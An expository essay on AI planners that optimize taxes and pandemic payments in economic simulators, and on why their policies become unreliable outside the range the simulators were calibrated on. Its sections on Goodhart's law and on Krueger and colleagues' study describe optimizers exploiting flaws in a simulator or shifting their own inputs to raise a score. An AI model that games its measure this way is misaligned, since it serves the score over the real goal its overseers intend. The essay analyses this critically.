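# Simulated economic policies beyond the range a model was calibrated on

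## How policies are optimized on simulated populations

Simulation-based policy design uses a computer model of an economy to find a tax, subsidy or other rule that produces good outcomes. The model, called a simulator, represents people, firms or states that respond to a policy, and it returns outcomes such as incomes and tax revenue. An algorithm called a planner tries many policies on the simulator and looks for the one with the best simulated outcome. Economists have used simulators for decades to estimate the effects of policies that somebody else proposed, but letting an algorithm choose the policy is newer.

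Prescott and Kydland (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, pointed out that researchers cannot place the people of a whole country in a chosen environment and record what they do, but can build a model economy and compute how the people in it behave. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that a simulator can produce millions of trial runs under any policy at almost no expense, whereas an economist with historical records usually has to work with the variation in those records.

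### What a simulator contains

In the journal version of that paper, *The Computational Experiment* (1996), a model economy consists of households, firms and often a government. Simulators of taxpayers often leave out the firms, and a single worker is enough to show how the remaining parts interact.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested a learned tax planner first on a very simple economy of 100 workers. Each worker chooses a number of hours, l, between 0 and 100. A worker with an hourly wage v earns v × l before tax, and the worker's preferences take the form of a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome for that person:

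utility = income after tax − 0.0005 × l^3.5

The first term is the benefit of money and the second is the burden of work. The exponent 3.5 makes each further hour more burdensome than the one before. The worker chooses only how many hours to work, given the wage and the 100-hour limit. With these values, a worker who earns 20 an hour and pays no tax does best at about 42 hours. If the government takes half of everything the worker earns, the best choice falls to about 32 hours. This reaction follows from the utility function, above all from the exponent, and not from a rule the modeller wrote for a 50 percent tax.

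The government in this economy must balance its budget. It returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares, so total income is the same before and after tax. Without this rule, a planner could score well by creating money.

Larger simulators include more people and more kinds of decisions. A firm can take the worker's place, choosing prices and wages to maximize profit. Rawat describes a model in which ten such firms deal with 100 worker-consumers and a tax-setting government. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the calculating worker with a language model. Each of up to 100 workers received a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old technology company founder who feels that higher taxes punish success, and the language model chose that person's hours each week.

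### Calibration and validation

Calibration means setting a simulator's parameters so that its output matches observed data. In his Nobel lecture, Kydland compared a model to a thermometer. We know what a thermometer should read in ice water and in boiling water, and a model should likewise give approximately correct answers to questions whose answers we already know.

Karten and colleagues calibrated their workers' skills to the 2023 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. They fitted a curve to its incomes and drew each worker's skill from that curve, assuming that everyone works 40 hours a week. Zheng and colleagues calibrated their larger simulation more loosely, choosing skills and labour costs so that the resulting spread of incomes roughly matched that of the United States in 2018.

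Validation compares a simulator's output with facts that weren't used to set its parameters. It is easy to confuse with calibration. Karten and colleagues show that their curve fits US incomes well over four orders of magnitude, but the curve and the incomes came from the same survey. A snapshot of incomes also contains very little information about how people's hours would change under a different tax. Two simulators could reproduce the same snapshot even if workers barely react to taxes in one and react strongly in the other. A harder test would be to simulate a past tax reform and compare the predicted change in incomes with the actual change. Modellers can only run this test on reforms that governments have carried out, so passing it gives less reason to trust the simulator's predictions for taxes far outside the range of those reforms.

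### The two-level search

The modeller chooses the score that the planner maximizes. Zheng and colleagues used both an average of workers' utilities that gives more weight to people with low incomes and total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Choosing a score is a value judgement, and a different score can lead to a different tax.

Their planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points. That makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules, too many to test one by one. Nor can the planner score a schedule until the workers have reacted to it. The search therefore runs on two levels, with the planner as leader and the workers as followers (game theorists call this a Stackelberg game):

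1. The planner announces a tax schedule.
2. Each worker tries different amounts of work under that schedule, observes the utility that results, and moves towards the choices that paid off.
3. The simulator collects the tax, returns the revenue to the workers and computes the planner's score.
4. The planner compares this score with earlier ones and adjusts the schedule.
5. The workers adapt to the new schedule, and the cycle repeats until further changes bring no improvement to either side.

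Zheng and colleagues trained both levels by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favor actions that earn more reward. In newer systems, the planner is a language model. In *TaxAgent* (2025), for instance, the model acts as the government and proposes tax rates. Simulated households respond, and the updated figures on households and the wider economy go into the prompt for the next proposal. The planner in *LLM Economist* works from a record of the best tax schedules so far and can change each bracket's rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time.

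Karten and colleagues varied the length of the "tax year", the number of steps that workers have to adapt before the planner may change the rates. The planner reached 62.3 percent of the best attainable welfare with 8 steps per year and 90 percent with 128, and a longer year brought no further gain. Short years probably do worse because the planner evaluates each tax before workers have finished responding to it.

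Training the workers and the planner together is also unstable because, as Rawat explains, each side's problem changes whenever the other changes its behaviour. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by staggering the training. The workers first learned to earn income without taxes, then trained under highly random tax rates so that they learned to respond to a wide range of schedules. The planner began to optimize in earnest only after that. These workers have experienced very high taxes, but only in the simulator and with the preferences that the modeller gave them.

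### Marginal tax rates and the response of income

The marginal tax rate is the share of one more unit of income that the government takes in tax. It usually differs from the average rate. In 2008 a married couple in the United States who filed jointly owed 35 cents of federal income tax on each dollar of taxable income above $357,700, and less on each dollar below that. The marginal rate is the one that matters when someone decides whether to earn a little more.

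Economists summarize people's reaction to it with the elasticity of taxable income, e. This is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax rises by one percent. If τ is the marginal tax rate and z is reported income, then

e = ((1 − τ) / z) × (dz / d(1 − τ))

At a tax rate of 50 percent, people keep 50 cents of each extra dollar. If e is 0.5 and the share they keep rises by one percent, to 50.5 cents, reported income rises by half a percent. The simulated worker with the exponent 3.5 has an e of 0.4 at every tax rate, because e equals 1/(3.5 − 1) for that utility function. Among real taxpayers, e reflects much more than hours worked. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, list effort, career choices, the form and timing of pay, tax avoidance and tax evasion among the responses it captures.

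With e in hand one can work out the tax rate that raises the most revenue. The derivation in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare takes a few lines. Let a single flat rate τ apply to all income, let e stay constant, and let θ stand for total income when the tax is zero. Total income at rate τ is then θ(1 − τ)^e, and revenue is

R = τ × θ(1 − τ)^e

Revenue peaks where a slightly higher rate adds as much as it loses:

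θ(1 − τ)^e = e × τ × θ(1 − τ)^(e−1)

The left side is the extra revenue that a higher rate would bring if nobody reacted. The right side is the revenue that disappears because reported incomes shrink. Dividing both sides by θ(1 − τ)^(e−1) leaves 1 − τ = eτ, and so the revenue-maximizing flat rate is

τ* = 1 / (1 + e)

For e = 0.5, which Saez and colleagues place in the middle to upper part of the published estimates, τ* is 1/1.5, or about 67 percent. Above that rate a tax increase loses money. (The figure is lower for a tax on high incomes alone. At the same e, Saez and colleagues calculate 55.6 percent for the top US bracket, because a higher top rate collects extra tax only on the slice of income above the threshold, while high earners respond as strongly as they would to an increase across the board.)

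The 67 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that e is constant. The lecture notes assume this only for small movements around an existing tax rate. Someone who measures e while rates move by a few points around 35 percent, and then recommends 67 percent, assumes that people would keep responding in the same proportion all the way up to that rate.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason for doubting such forecasts. The economic models of the time used equations that described how people had behaved in the past. Lucas argued that this behaviour was people's best response to their circumstances, including government policy. When the policy changes, the best response changes, and the old equations no longer describe how people behave.

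One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new machines. Economists had estimated how firms' investment depends on the cost of using a machine, including taxes, then simulated the effect of a credit as though firms expected it to last forever. But governments wanted to offer the credit in bad years and withdraw it in good ones.

Lucas used an interest rate of 14 percent and wear of 15 percent a year, so a machine priced at 100 costs a firm 29 a year to use. A permanent credit of 10 percent lowers the purchase price to 90, but it also lowers the value of the used machine by 10 percent, so the yearly cost falls only to 26.1. If the credit lasts for one year only, the firm buys at 90, pays 12.6 in interest and ends the year with a machine worth the full 85, so its cost for the year is 17.6. The temporary credit cuts the cost of using the machine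 by about four times as much as the permanent one, which gives firms a strong reason to buy before it ends.

Firms that know the credit comes and goes will also invest less while it is off, which widens the gap further. Lucas calculated that a credit absent for five years on average and then present for one would have an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied. In the extreme case of a credit that comes often and never lasts, the ratio was about 7. He added that a more realistic treatment of delays in investment would probably lower these figures somewhat. He concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate a new policy, since the forecasts succeed while the rules stay roughly the same.

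Economists responded by building structural models, whose parameters describe preferences and constraints that are meant to stay fixed when policy changes. The simulators described above follow the same idea, so Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". Their workers do choose anew whenever the tax changes, so the planner does not assume fixed reactions. But how realistic the new choices are depends on the workers' utility function and the actions available to them. A worker who can choose only hours, for example, will never emigrate, however high the tax. Rawat cautions that the gains reported for the AI Economist depend on the absence of responses outside the actions that the simulator allows. Zheng and colleagues also say that their results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

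The problem is more serious for the planner than it was for Lucas's forecasters, who mostly evaluated policies that governments were already considering. An algorithm free to set any rate from 0 to 100 percent picks the schedule with the highest score, and the score doesn't account for how closely the schedule resembles taxes that people have paid. The calibration data come only from those taxes, so the best simulated policy may be one that nobody has tried and the data don't cover.

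## What it means for a policy to leave the calibrated range

A simulator returns a number for any policy someone enters. It computes the revenue from a 95 percent tax the same way as from a 35 percent tax, and both results look equally precise. Some developers see being able to simulate any policy as a benefit. *G-Sim* (2025), a method for building simulators with the help of language models, lists exploring inputs outside the historical record among its uses. Whether the results can be trusted depends on what the calibration data contain.

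The calibrated range is the set of policies and conditions that occur in the calibration data. A term from *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea of leaving this range exact. The paper studies operators, such as retailers, that base their decisions on a simulator, and it calls each pairing of a situation and an action a cell. In a tax simulator, one cell might be a nurse who earns 30 an hour during a recession and faces a marginal rate of 45 percent. The simulator predicts a response for every cell, but each policy puts people into only some cells. A policy lies inside the calibrated range if the data include observed responses in all the cells that matter for its score.

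### New settings, new conditions and new combinations

The obvious way for a policy to leave the calibrated range is to use a setting that the data don't cover. If the data cover tax rates from 25 to 45 percent and the planner proposes 80 percent, no cell with that rate contains an observation. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a store that keeps its usual order and sells out, so the retailer doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If the simulator has a separate value for each cell, recalibration updates the values for orders the store has tried and leaves the larger order at its original value, however much sales data the same orders produce. Parikh and colleagues proved that when the response to an untried action drifts over time, recalibrating on the retailer's own data cannot detect the drift, and the accumulated loss grows with the square of elapsed time.

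A familiar policy setting can also lead to new conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends drivers down a small country road after a concert because an accident has partly blocked the main road. The recommendation is not unusual, but so many drivers follow it that the road jams. Similarly, if a country has had a 45 percent tax rate for two years and keeps it for thirty, fewer people may train for well-paid jobs. The simulator then has to predict the behaviour of a workforce unlike the one in the data.

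The third possibility is that a policy combines conditions that appear only separately in the data. The data may contain a 45 percent tax rate in boom years and a 25 percent rate in recessions, but never a 45 percent rate in a recession. This gap is harder to notice because checking the rates and the economic conditions separately won't reveal it. Similarly, past taxes could include every rate in every bracket and still cover almost none of the 1.8 billion schedules open to the planner of Zheng and colleagues. A response can also go unobserved because nobody recorded it, as with the one-year income survey that Karten and colleagues used.

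A cap on the tax rate keeps the planner away from new settings, but the planner can still reach new conditions and new combinations below the cap.

### The calibrated range and the training range

Simulators with learning agents also have a training range, the set of policies the agents encountered while learning, which is easy to mistake for the calibrated range. The simulated workers in Zheng and colleagues' model had a wide training range because they trained under random tax rates and, as Rawat adds, with a planner whose early choices the researchers kept spread out. These workers encountered a 90 percent tax rate, but nobody checked their response to it against human data.

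With a wage of 20 an hour and a tax of 90 percent, the simple worker from the previous section maximizes its utility by working about 17 hours. A learning agent with the same utility function that has never been trained at such a tax might choose badly, perhaps working 30 hours or none. Training at 90 percent brings the agent close to 17.

But the 17 hours come from the exponent 3.5, which the modellers chose. With an exponent of 5, and the burden of work rescaled so that the untaxed worker still chooses 42 hours, the best choice at a 90 percent tax is about 24 hours. A well-trained agent would find that number just as reliably. Wide training shows that the agents have solved the problem the modellers gave them, but it provides no evidence that real people would solve the same problem.

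### Three curves that fit the same data

A small example shows how much can depend on the part of a simulator that no data have checked. Suppose the data cover tax rates from 25 to 45 percent, and a single flat rate τ applies to all income. Let z be taxable income, measured so that the constant-elasticity curve below equals 1 when there is no tax. Three response curves pass through the same two points, at 25 and 45 percent (ln is the natural logarithm):

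- constant response: z = (1 − τ)^0.25
- fading response: ln z = 0.025 − 0.388 × τ
- growing response: ln z = 0.141 − 0.160 / (1 − τ)

The curves are named for how the elasticity of taxable income changes with the tax rate. On the constant curve it is 0.25 at every rate. On the fading curve it falls from 0.29 at a 25 percent tax to 0.21 at 45 percent, and on the growing curve it rises from 0.21 to 0.29 over the same range. Between the two matched points, the fading and growing curves stay within about 0.3 percent of the constant curve and within 0.6 percent of each other. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure income at a 35 percent tax to within a fraction of a percent.

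All three curves also imply that raising the rate from 25 to 45 percent increased revenue by 67 percent. They part company above 45 percent:

| Response curve | Revenue change, 45% to 50% | 45% to 60% | 45% to 80% | Revenue-maximizing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +8.5% | +23% | +38% | 80% |
| Fading | +9.0% | +26% | +55% | 100% |
| Growing | +7.9% | +20% | +7% | 67% |

On the constant curve, the revenue-maximizing rate is 1/(1 + e) = 1/1.25, or 80 percent. On the fading curve, revenue keeps rising until τ reaches 1/0.388, which is far above 100 percent, so the planner chooses the upper limit. On the growing curve, revenue peaks where (1 − τ)² = 0.160 × τ, at about 67 percent. At a tax rate of 80 percent, the elasticity is 0.08 on the fading curve and 0.80 on the growing one.

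Going slightly outside the range does little harm here, since the three predictions for a 50 percent tax differ by only about one percentage point. The disagreement becomes serious farther outside the range, where an unrestricted planner is likely to set the tax.

On the fading curve, people taxed at 100 percent would still report 81 percent of the income they reported at a 45 percent tax. Hardly anyone would believe that, but the reason for rejecting it is common sense rather than the data. But the remaining curves don't set limits on what could happen. A fourth curve, on which ln z falls linearly with 1/(1 − τ)², passes through the same two points and stays within 0.6 percent of the constant curve between them. On that curve, raising the rate from 45 to 80 percent cuts revenue by 41 percent.

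### The argument and its weak points

The worry about optimized policies is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The planner's best policy lies outside the calibrated range.
2. A good fit inside the range does not determine how people behave outside it.
3. Therefore part of the predicted gain comes from the modeller's assumptions and not from the data.

The best policy may lie outside the calibrated range. Engineers regularly face a similar situation when they optimize designs from a fixed set of records. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of test problems, including robot bodies and DNA sequences, where the task is to find a better design without building any new ones. The paper reports that in almost all practical problems of this type, the best designs lie in the tail of the data. It also warns that searching for the highest predicted value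 tends to produce unfamiliar designs that the prediction model overrates.

Rawat's pricing simulation illustrates how much a program can lose by going beyond its data. A shop chooses among ten prices to sell 30 units of perishable stock, and several programs learn from its past records, in which prices stayed near a preferred level for each state of demand. A program that imitated the shop's past choices earned 96.8 percent of the best possible return. A standard learning program without protection against extrapolation earned 24.7 percent, because it could assign high values to prices the records didn't contain.

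Still, the premise can be false. If the elasticity were a constant 1.5, the revenue-maximizing rate would be 40 percent, well inside the range of the data. A modeller can also make the premise false by restricting the search to tried policies, but Trabucco and colleagues point out that improving on the best known design usually requires moving at least somewhat away from the data. So the premise needs checking for each simulator and each score, which is easy once the planner has produced its policy.

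The three curves support the second premise, but one objection is that they are only curves, whereas the preferences and constraints in a structural model may carry over to new policies. Trabucco and colleagues give a simple case in which structure carries over. They used the function −x² − y², which is highest where x and y are both zero, with data that didn't include that point. The search still found designs much better than any in the data, because it could combine the best x with the best y. Parikh and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an analyst with a structural model of demand can work out the response to orders that a store has never placed.

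This is the best reply for a defender of an optimized policy, but it depends on the assumed structure. Combining the best x with the best y works because each contributes separately to the total, and the data alone may not show that they do. In a tax system the brackets interact, since a person who moves from one to another changes the revenue from both. The structure may also leave out a response that appears only at very high rates, such as moving abroad. The second premise therefore holds for the data on their own, and the defender has to argue for the structure.

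Another objection to this conclusion is that a gain based on assumptions can still be real. If people do follow the constant curve, an 80 percent tax will raise 38 percent more revenue than a 45 percent tax, even if there was little evidence for the curve beforehand. Parikh and colleagues proved something similar for their setting. If the system hasn't changed since calibration, no strategy of collecting further data improves on the policy the simulator recommends.

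There is also recent field evidence that simulating an untried policy can be more useful than real data from old ones. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied two occasions when a large retailer introduced a new ordering program, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 products for three months. To forecast how many goods would arrive at the retailer's warehouses, they trained one model on simulated runs of the new program and an identical one on real records from earlier programs, then compared both with what happened. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the simulator-trained model had an average error of 11.7 percent against 14.8 percent for the other model in the first study, and 15.3 percent against 27.8 percent in the second. It also had the smaller average error at every other horizon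 they reported.

This result is evidence against rejecting all extrapolation, but it transfers poorly to taxes. The new element was a computer program that Wang and colleagues could run inside the simulator, so they knew exactly how it would behave. Researchers simulating a new tax have to guess how people will respond to it. The rest of the supply-chain simulator was simple. It replayed historical customer demand, on the assumption that orders don't affect it, and tracked stock by adding arrivals and subtracting sales. Wang and colleagues also note that their evidence comes from a single supply-chain simulator. Even there, the simulated quantities matched the records better for products that had run under the new program than for products under the baseline, so checking the simulator on one policy didn't establish how accurate it was for another.

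### How the problem differs from its neighbours

An optimized policy can also perform worse than predicted for several other reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is sampling error. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good tax schedules, and chance gives each score an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The highest score will be about 5 percent too high on average, because the planner is selecting the schedule with the largest upward error. More simulation runs reduce this error. The three-curve example involves no chance, so a million more runs on the constant curve would return the same 38 percent.

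Performative prediction is a term for predictions that change the outcome they are about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate it with a bank that considers an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear after the bank starts to use a model with parameters θ. The best model is the one with the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest average error on the data that it produces itself:

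PR(θ) = average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

In practice, firms often retrain a model on the data its last version produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on its own data. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, one can confirm that a model is stable by examining it alone, but finding the best model requires exploring the data that every possible model would produce.

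A tax simulator is an estimate of such a function D, with the tax in place of θ. People react to every tax, including those inside the calibrated range, and the simulator allows for this by letting its workers adjust. Leaving the range means relying on a part of D that nobody has observed. Reaction and extrapolation occur together in an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). If a lender starts to offer cheap loans to people whom its old model considered risky, some of them may now be able to repay. Data from loans made at high interest rates would not have shown this. But the two problems also occur separately. One task in *Design-Bench* is to find a superconducting material that works at a high temperature. Materials don't react to predictions, yet the search can easily propose a formula unlike any of the 21,263 in the dataset.

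Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In one of their tests, a program had to predict two random numbers, and a bad guess at one made the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but they often began to when the researchers added an outer loop that copied the best-scoring programs and discarded the worst.

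Krueger and colleagues are concerned that a program may gain from a change it shouldn't cause. A tax planner, by contrast, is meant to change incomes, so the question is whether the data cover the conditions that result. Krueger and colleagues separate a change in who is present from a change in how a given person behaves, and a high tax can cause both if some top earners emigrate and the others report less income. Conditions can also leave the calibrated range without any action by an algorithm, as in their example of a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used in snow.

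Leaving the calibrated range most closely resembles extremal Goodhart, one of several forms of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes it from the regressional form, in which a measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimization pushes the system out of the range where the measure and the goal went together and into a region where it behaves very differently. For a simulated policy, the measure is the simulated score and the goal is the real outcome.

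When a policy leaves the calibrated range, there is a lack of evidence about whether the breakdown described by extremal Goodhart will occur. If people follow the constant curve, an 80 percent tax leaves the range without causing a breakdown. How bad a breakdown can be depends on the largest errors, not the typical ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. When very large gaps are likely enough, pushing the measure further can reduce the goal itself, which the paper calls the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization is merely useless. A planner that uses the constant curve when the fourth curve is true has an error of at most 0.6 percent at any rate between 25 and 45 percent. At the 80 percent rate it recommends, it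 predicts more than twice the revenue that the tax would collect.

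## Learned policies that left the calibrated range

Published planners rest on very different amounts of data. Where a planner left the calibrated range depends on which responses the researchers measured and which they assumed. The clearest case is a simulator of the Covid-19 pandemic in which the response to restrictions comes from data but the response to government payments is an assumption.

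### The pandemic planner

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the AI Economist, previously used for income tax, to pandemic policy in the United States. The planner is the federal government, which sets a daily payment to every resident, from $0 to about $55 in 20 steps, and can revise it every 90 days. The followers are 51 governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each sets the strictness of local restrictions on a ten-level scale and can change it at most once every 28 days. Both sides learn by trial and error to raise a score that combines a health index, which falls with each Covid death, and an economic index, which rises with output.

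The researchers estimated the simulator's parameters from data up to November 2020 and used December to tune the fitting procedure. Two relations contain most of what they fitted to the data. A state's infection rate is a linear function of how strict its restrictions were 29 days earlier, a delay the researchers chose because it gave the strongest correlation. A state's unemployment depends on its past changes in strictness, through effects that fade at different speeds. Only restrictions change either rate, so simulated people don't become more careful when deaths rise around them or tire of a lockdown.

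The effect of federal payments has no such basis. Trott and colleagues took the dates and amounts of the real payments from a public tracker but estimated no response to them. Payments enter through an accounting rule:

state output = production of the people at work + federal payments

federal output = sum of the state outputs − c × federal payments

Here c is the cost of borrowing a dollar, which is at least 1. A dollar sent to a state counts as a dollar of extra output there and as a loss of c − 1 dollars for the country. Nobody in the simulator spends the money, uses it to stay home while ill, or turns down a job because of it.

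Federal payments can help the federal score only by changing what governors do. If a state's output is x times its normal level, its economic score is 2 − 1/x, so the same loss of output lowers the score more when output is already low. For example, if restrictions have cut a state's output to 90 percent of normal, a further tightening that reduces output by another 5 points would lower the score by 0.065. If federal payments add 20 points, the same tightening reduces output from 110 to 105 percent and lowers the score by only 0.043, about a third less, which gives the governor less reason to avoid it.

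It is unclear whether real governors respond this way. The researchers inferred how much each governor cares about health by assuming that the governor's 2020 restrictions were their best choice. The calibration does not measure how restrictions change when payments change.

The fitted part of the simulator works moderately well. When the researchers ran it with the real policies, the simulated national curves for unemployment and deaths closely followed the real ones. Relative to population, its predictions account for 80 percent of the variation in unemployment and 39 percent of the variation in deaths in the 2020 data. For early 2021, which the researchers kept out of the fitting, the figures are 54 and 35 percent. The 2021 check is a real forecast, but it uses the policies governments actually followed. As Lucas argued, a model can pass such a test and still mispredict the effects of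 a new policy.

The planner's choices went far from the real total in both directions, depending on the goal. (The amounts per resident assume a population of 330 million.)

| Run | Total federal payments | Per resident, about |
|---|---|---|
| Real policy | $630 billion | $1,900 |
| Learned policy, default goal | $35 billion | $100 |
| Learned policy, federal weight on health four times as high | $4.4 trillion | $13,000 |

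Under the default goal, federal welfare came out 4.7 percent higher than under the real policies. Trott and colleagues give two reasons. The learned restrictions start stricter and loosen sooner, causing more unemployment on average but considerably fewer deaths. The planner also pays out very little, which is expected given the accounting rule. Each dollar paid lowers the federal score, and the loss is partly offset only if the payment makes a governor stricter. The simulator has no households that need the payments, so need doesn't enter the calculation.

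When the federal planner's weight on health rises fourfold, making governors stricter raises its score much more, and payments reach seven times the real total, or about a fifth of US output in 2019. The simulated governors had trained on payments of many sizes because the planner's choices were close to random early in training. This widened their training range but not the calibrated range. The 28- and 90-day limits slow policy changes, but the score has no penalty for policies far from the data.

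Even the 4.7 percent figure depends on simulations outside the calibrated range. To put deaths and output on a common scale, the researchers ran the simulator once with every state fully open throughout and once with every state fully closed. No state followed either course for the whole period. The two runs define the 0 and 1 of each index, and the researchers also used them to infer how much weight each government gives to health.

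### Why the sensitivity test does not cover extrapolation

Trott and colleagues checked whether the gain holds when the simulator has errors. They multiplied the effect of restrictions on infection rates by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and the effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, then compared the learned policy, without retraining it, with the real policy at each combination. The learned policy did better at most combinations and lost its lead only when the changes were large.

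This test is useful for errors of measurement, such as official unemployment figures that are too low. But multiplying a straight line by a number leaves it straight, so no factor between 0.85 and 1.15 can reproduce a case where the first few restrictions prevent most infections and the last few prevent almost none, or where a second lockdown works less well than the first. The test also does not vary the accounting rule for payments, although both the $35 billion and the $4.4 trillion depend on it.

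In the three-curve example, the constant curve has an exponent of 0.25. Multiplying that exponent by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the same range as in the unemployment test, lowers the predicted revenue gain from raising the tax rate from 45 to 80 percent from 57 percent to 22 percent. The same tax increase raises revenue by only 7 percent on the growing curve and reduces it by 41 percent on the fourth curve. A modeller who varied only the constant curve's exponent would call the gain robust, since it is positive throughout that range.

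Those two curves fit the data between 25 and 45 percent, but most of the rescaled ones don't. With a rescaling factor of 1.5, a rise from 25 to 45 percent cuts income by about 4 percent more than it does in the data. Rescaling therefore varies the strength of the response, which is largely known from the data, without varying its shape, which is still uncertain.

The researchers acknowledge that their model "extrapolates the behavior of unemployment and transmission rates" to pandemic situations that have not occurred in the real world. They also say that they have no data to rule out a spurious correlation between restrictions and outcomes, and that real use would require continual recalibration. They do not endorse the learned policies for real policymaking.

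### Planners that set taxes

Unlike the pandemic study, the AI Economist's tax study used no outside datasets, as Zheng and colleagues report, and its only link to a real economy is a rough resemblance to US incomes. The main results come from a small simulated world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses over ten tax years. The benchmark was Emmanuel Saez's formula, which computes optimal tax rates from the income distribution and the elasticity of taxable income. With four agents, the learned tax schedule beat the benchmark by 8 percent on the welfare measure that favours people with low incomes and by 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent.

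The four-agent schedule sets its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues trace the advantage largely to interactions between agents that the Saez formula ignores. When the rate in the second-highest bracket rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the agents who sell these materials earn less, although their own incomes never reach that bracket.

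A standard regression on the simulated tax and income records estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula gave the best results with a value of around 3. The revenue-maximizing flat tax would be 53 percent at an elasticity of 0.87 and 25 percent at 3. The researchers could record every transaction in the simulation, and the regression still gave an estimate that was poor for choosing a policy, which suggests that more data of the usual kind may not settle the question.

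It is unclear how much of this carries over to a real economy. The agents can shift income between tax years but, like the workers in the simpler economy, cannot emigrate. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on several maps, and the best tax schedule depended on which agents started near the resources. They see this as evidence that the method adapts, but it also means that a schedule suited to one simulated world can be wrong for a slightly different one. The study has no data to show which world is closest to the real one.

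Calibrating to national data doesn't remove the difficulty if the data don't show how households respond to taxes. Rawat describes TaxAI, a tax simulator calibrated to US data, in which Mi and colleagues (2025) trained a government that faces 1,000 households. The learned policy produced a fourfold gain in GDP per head over the Saez schedule and a nineteenfold gain over the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform has had an effect close to this size. More likely, the simulated households behave unrealistically under at least one of the schedules. Common sense is enough to reject a nineteenfold gain, but not an 8 percent gain that arose in the same way.

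*LLM Economist* takes workers' skills from survey data and their reactions to tax from a language model. Karten and colleagues tested the planner in two settings. In one, workers have a conventional utility function. In the other, the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. The researchers set this amount so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves a worker's utility. Neither the size of this loss nor the standards for satisfaction come from a survey. For example, one simulated entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 was satisfied because the tax left 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and took about 22 percent of income overall, below a limit of 25.

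In the setting with satisfaction, the learned schedule raised social welfare by 93 percent over the US federal rates. Karten and colleagues follow one worker whose utility starts roughly 30,000 units below the conventional level and nearly reaches it as the planner adjusts its rates. Dissatisfaction halves a worker's utility, so removing that penalty would double it. Much of the 93 percent may therefore come from simulated workers who stopped being dissatisfied. That part of the gain depends on the size of the penalty, which the researchers chose, and on a language model's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a teacher will accept.

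The Saez schedule did better than the planner in both of the paper's direct comparisons, although the abstract reports an improvement over Saez schedules. In the setting with satisfaction, the Saez schedule gained 114 percent over the US rates, while the planner gained 93 percent. The researchers had found that Saez schedule by searching around the planner's solution, so the planner had not reached the simulator's optimum.

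In another test, replacing the small language model with a stronger one raised welfare from 90 to 98 percent of what was attainable. But better optimization doesn't make the simulated workers more realistic, and a planner that searches more thoroughly also exploits any mistakes in the simulator more.

The paper does not test its model under unfamiliar conditions, for example by simulating a past tax reform. It only lists limitations: skills never change, workers adjust their hours within a single tax year, and a different language model could shift the welfare levels.

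### Language models in macroeconomic simulators

The newest planner uses established economic models instead of a purpose-built world. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) connects a small language model to six macroeconomic simulators. In dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed. It then chooses a policy instrument, such as the interest rate, and how far to move it. Each simulator limits the size of a move, and the language model loses part of its reward if it proposes one outside those limits. The limits apply only to single moves, so a series of permitted moves can still lead to conditions that the simulator's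 calibration data never covered.

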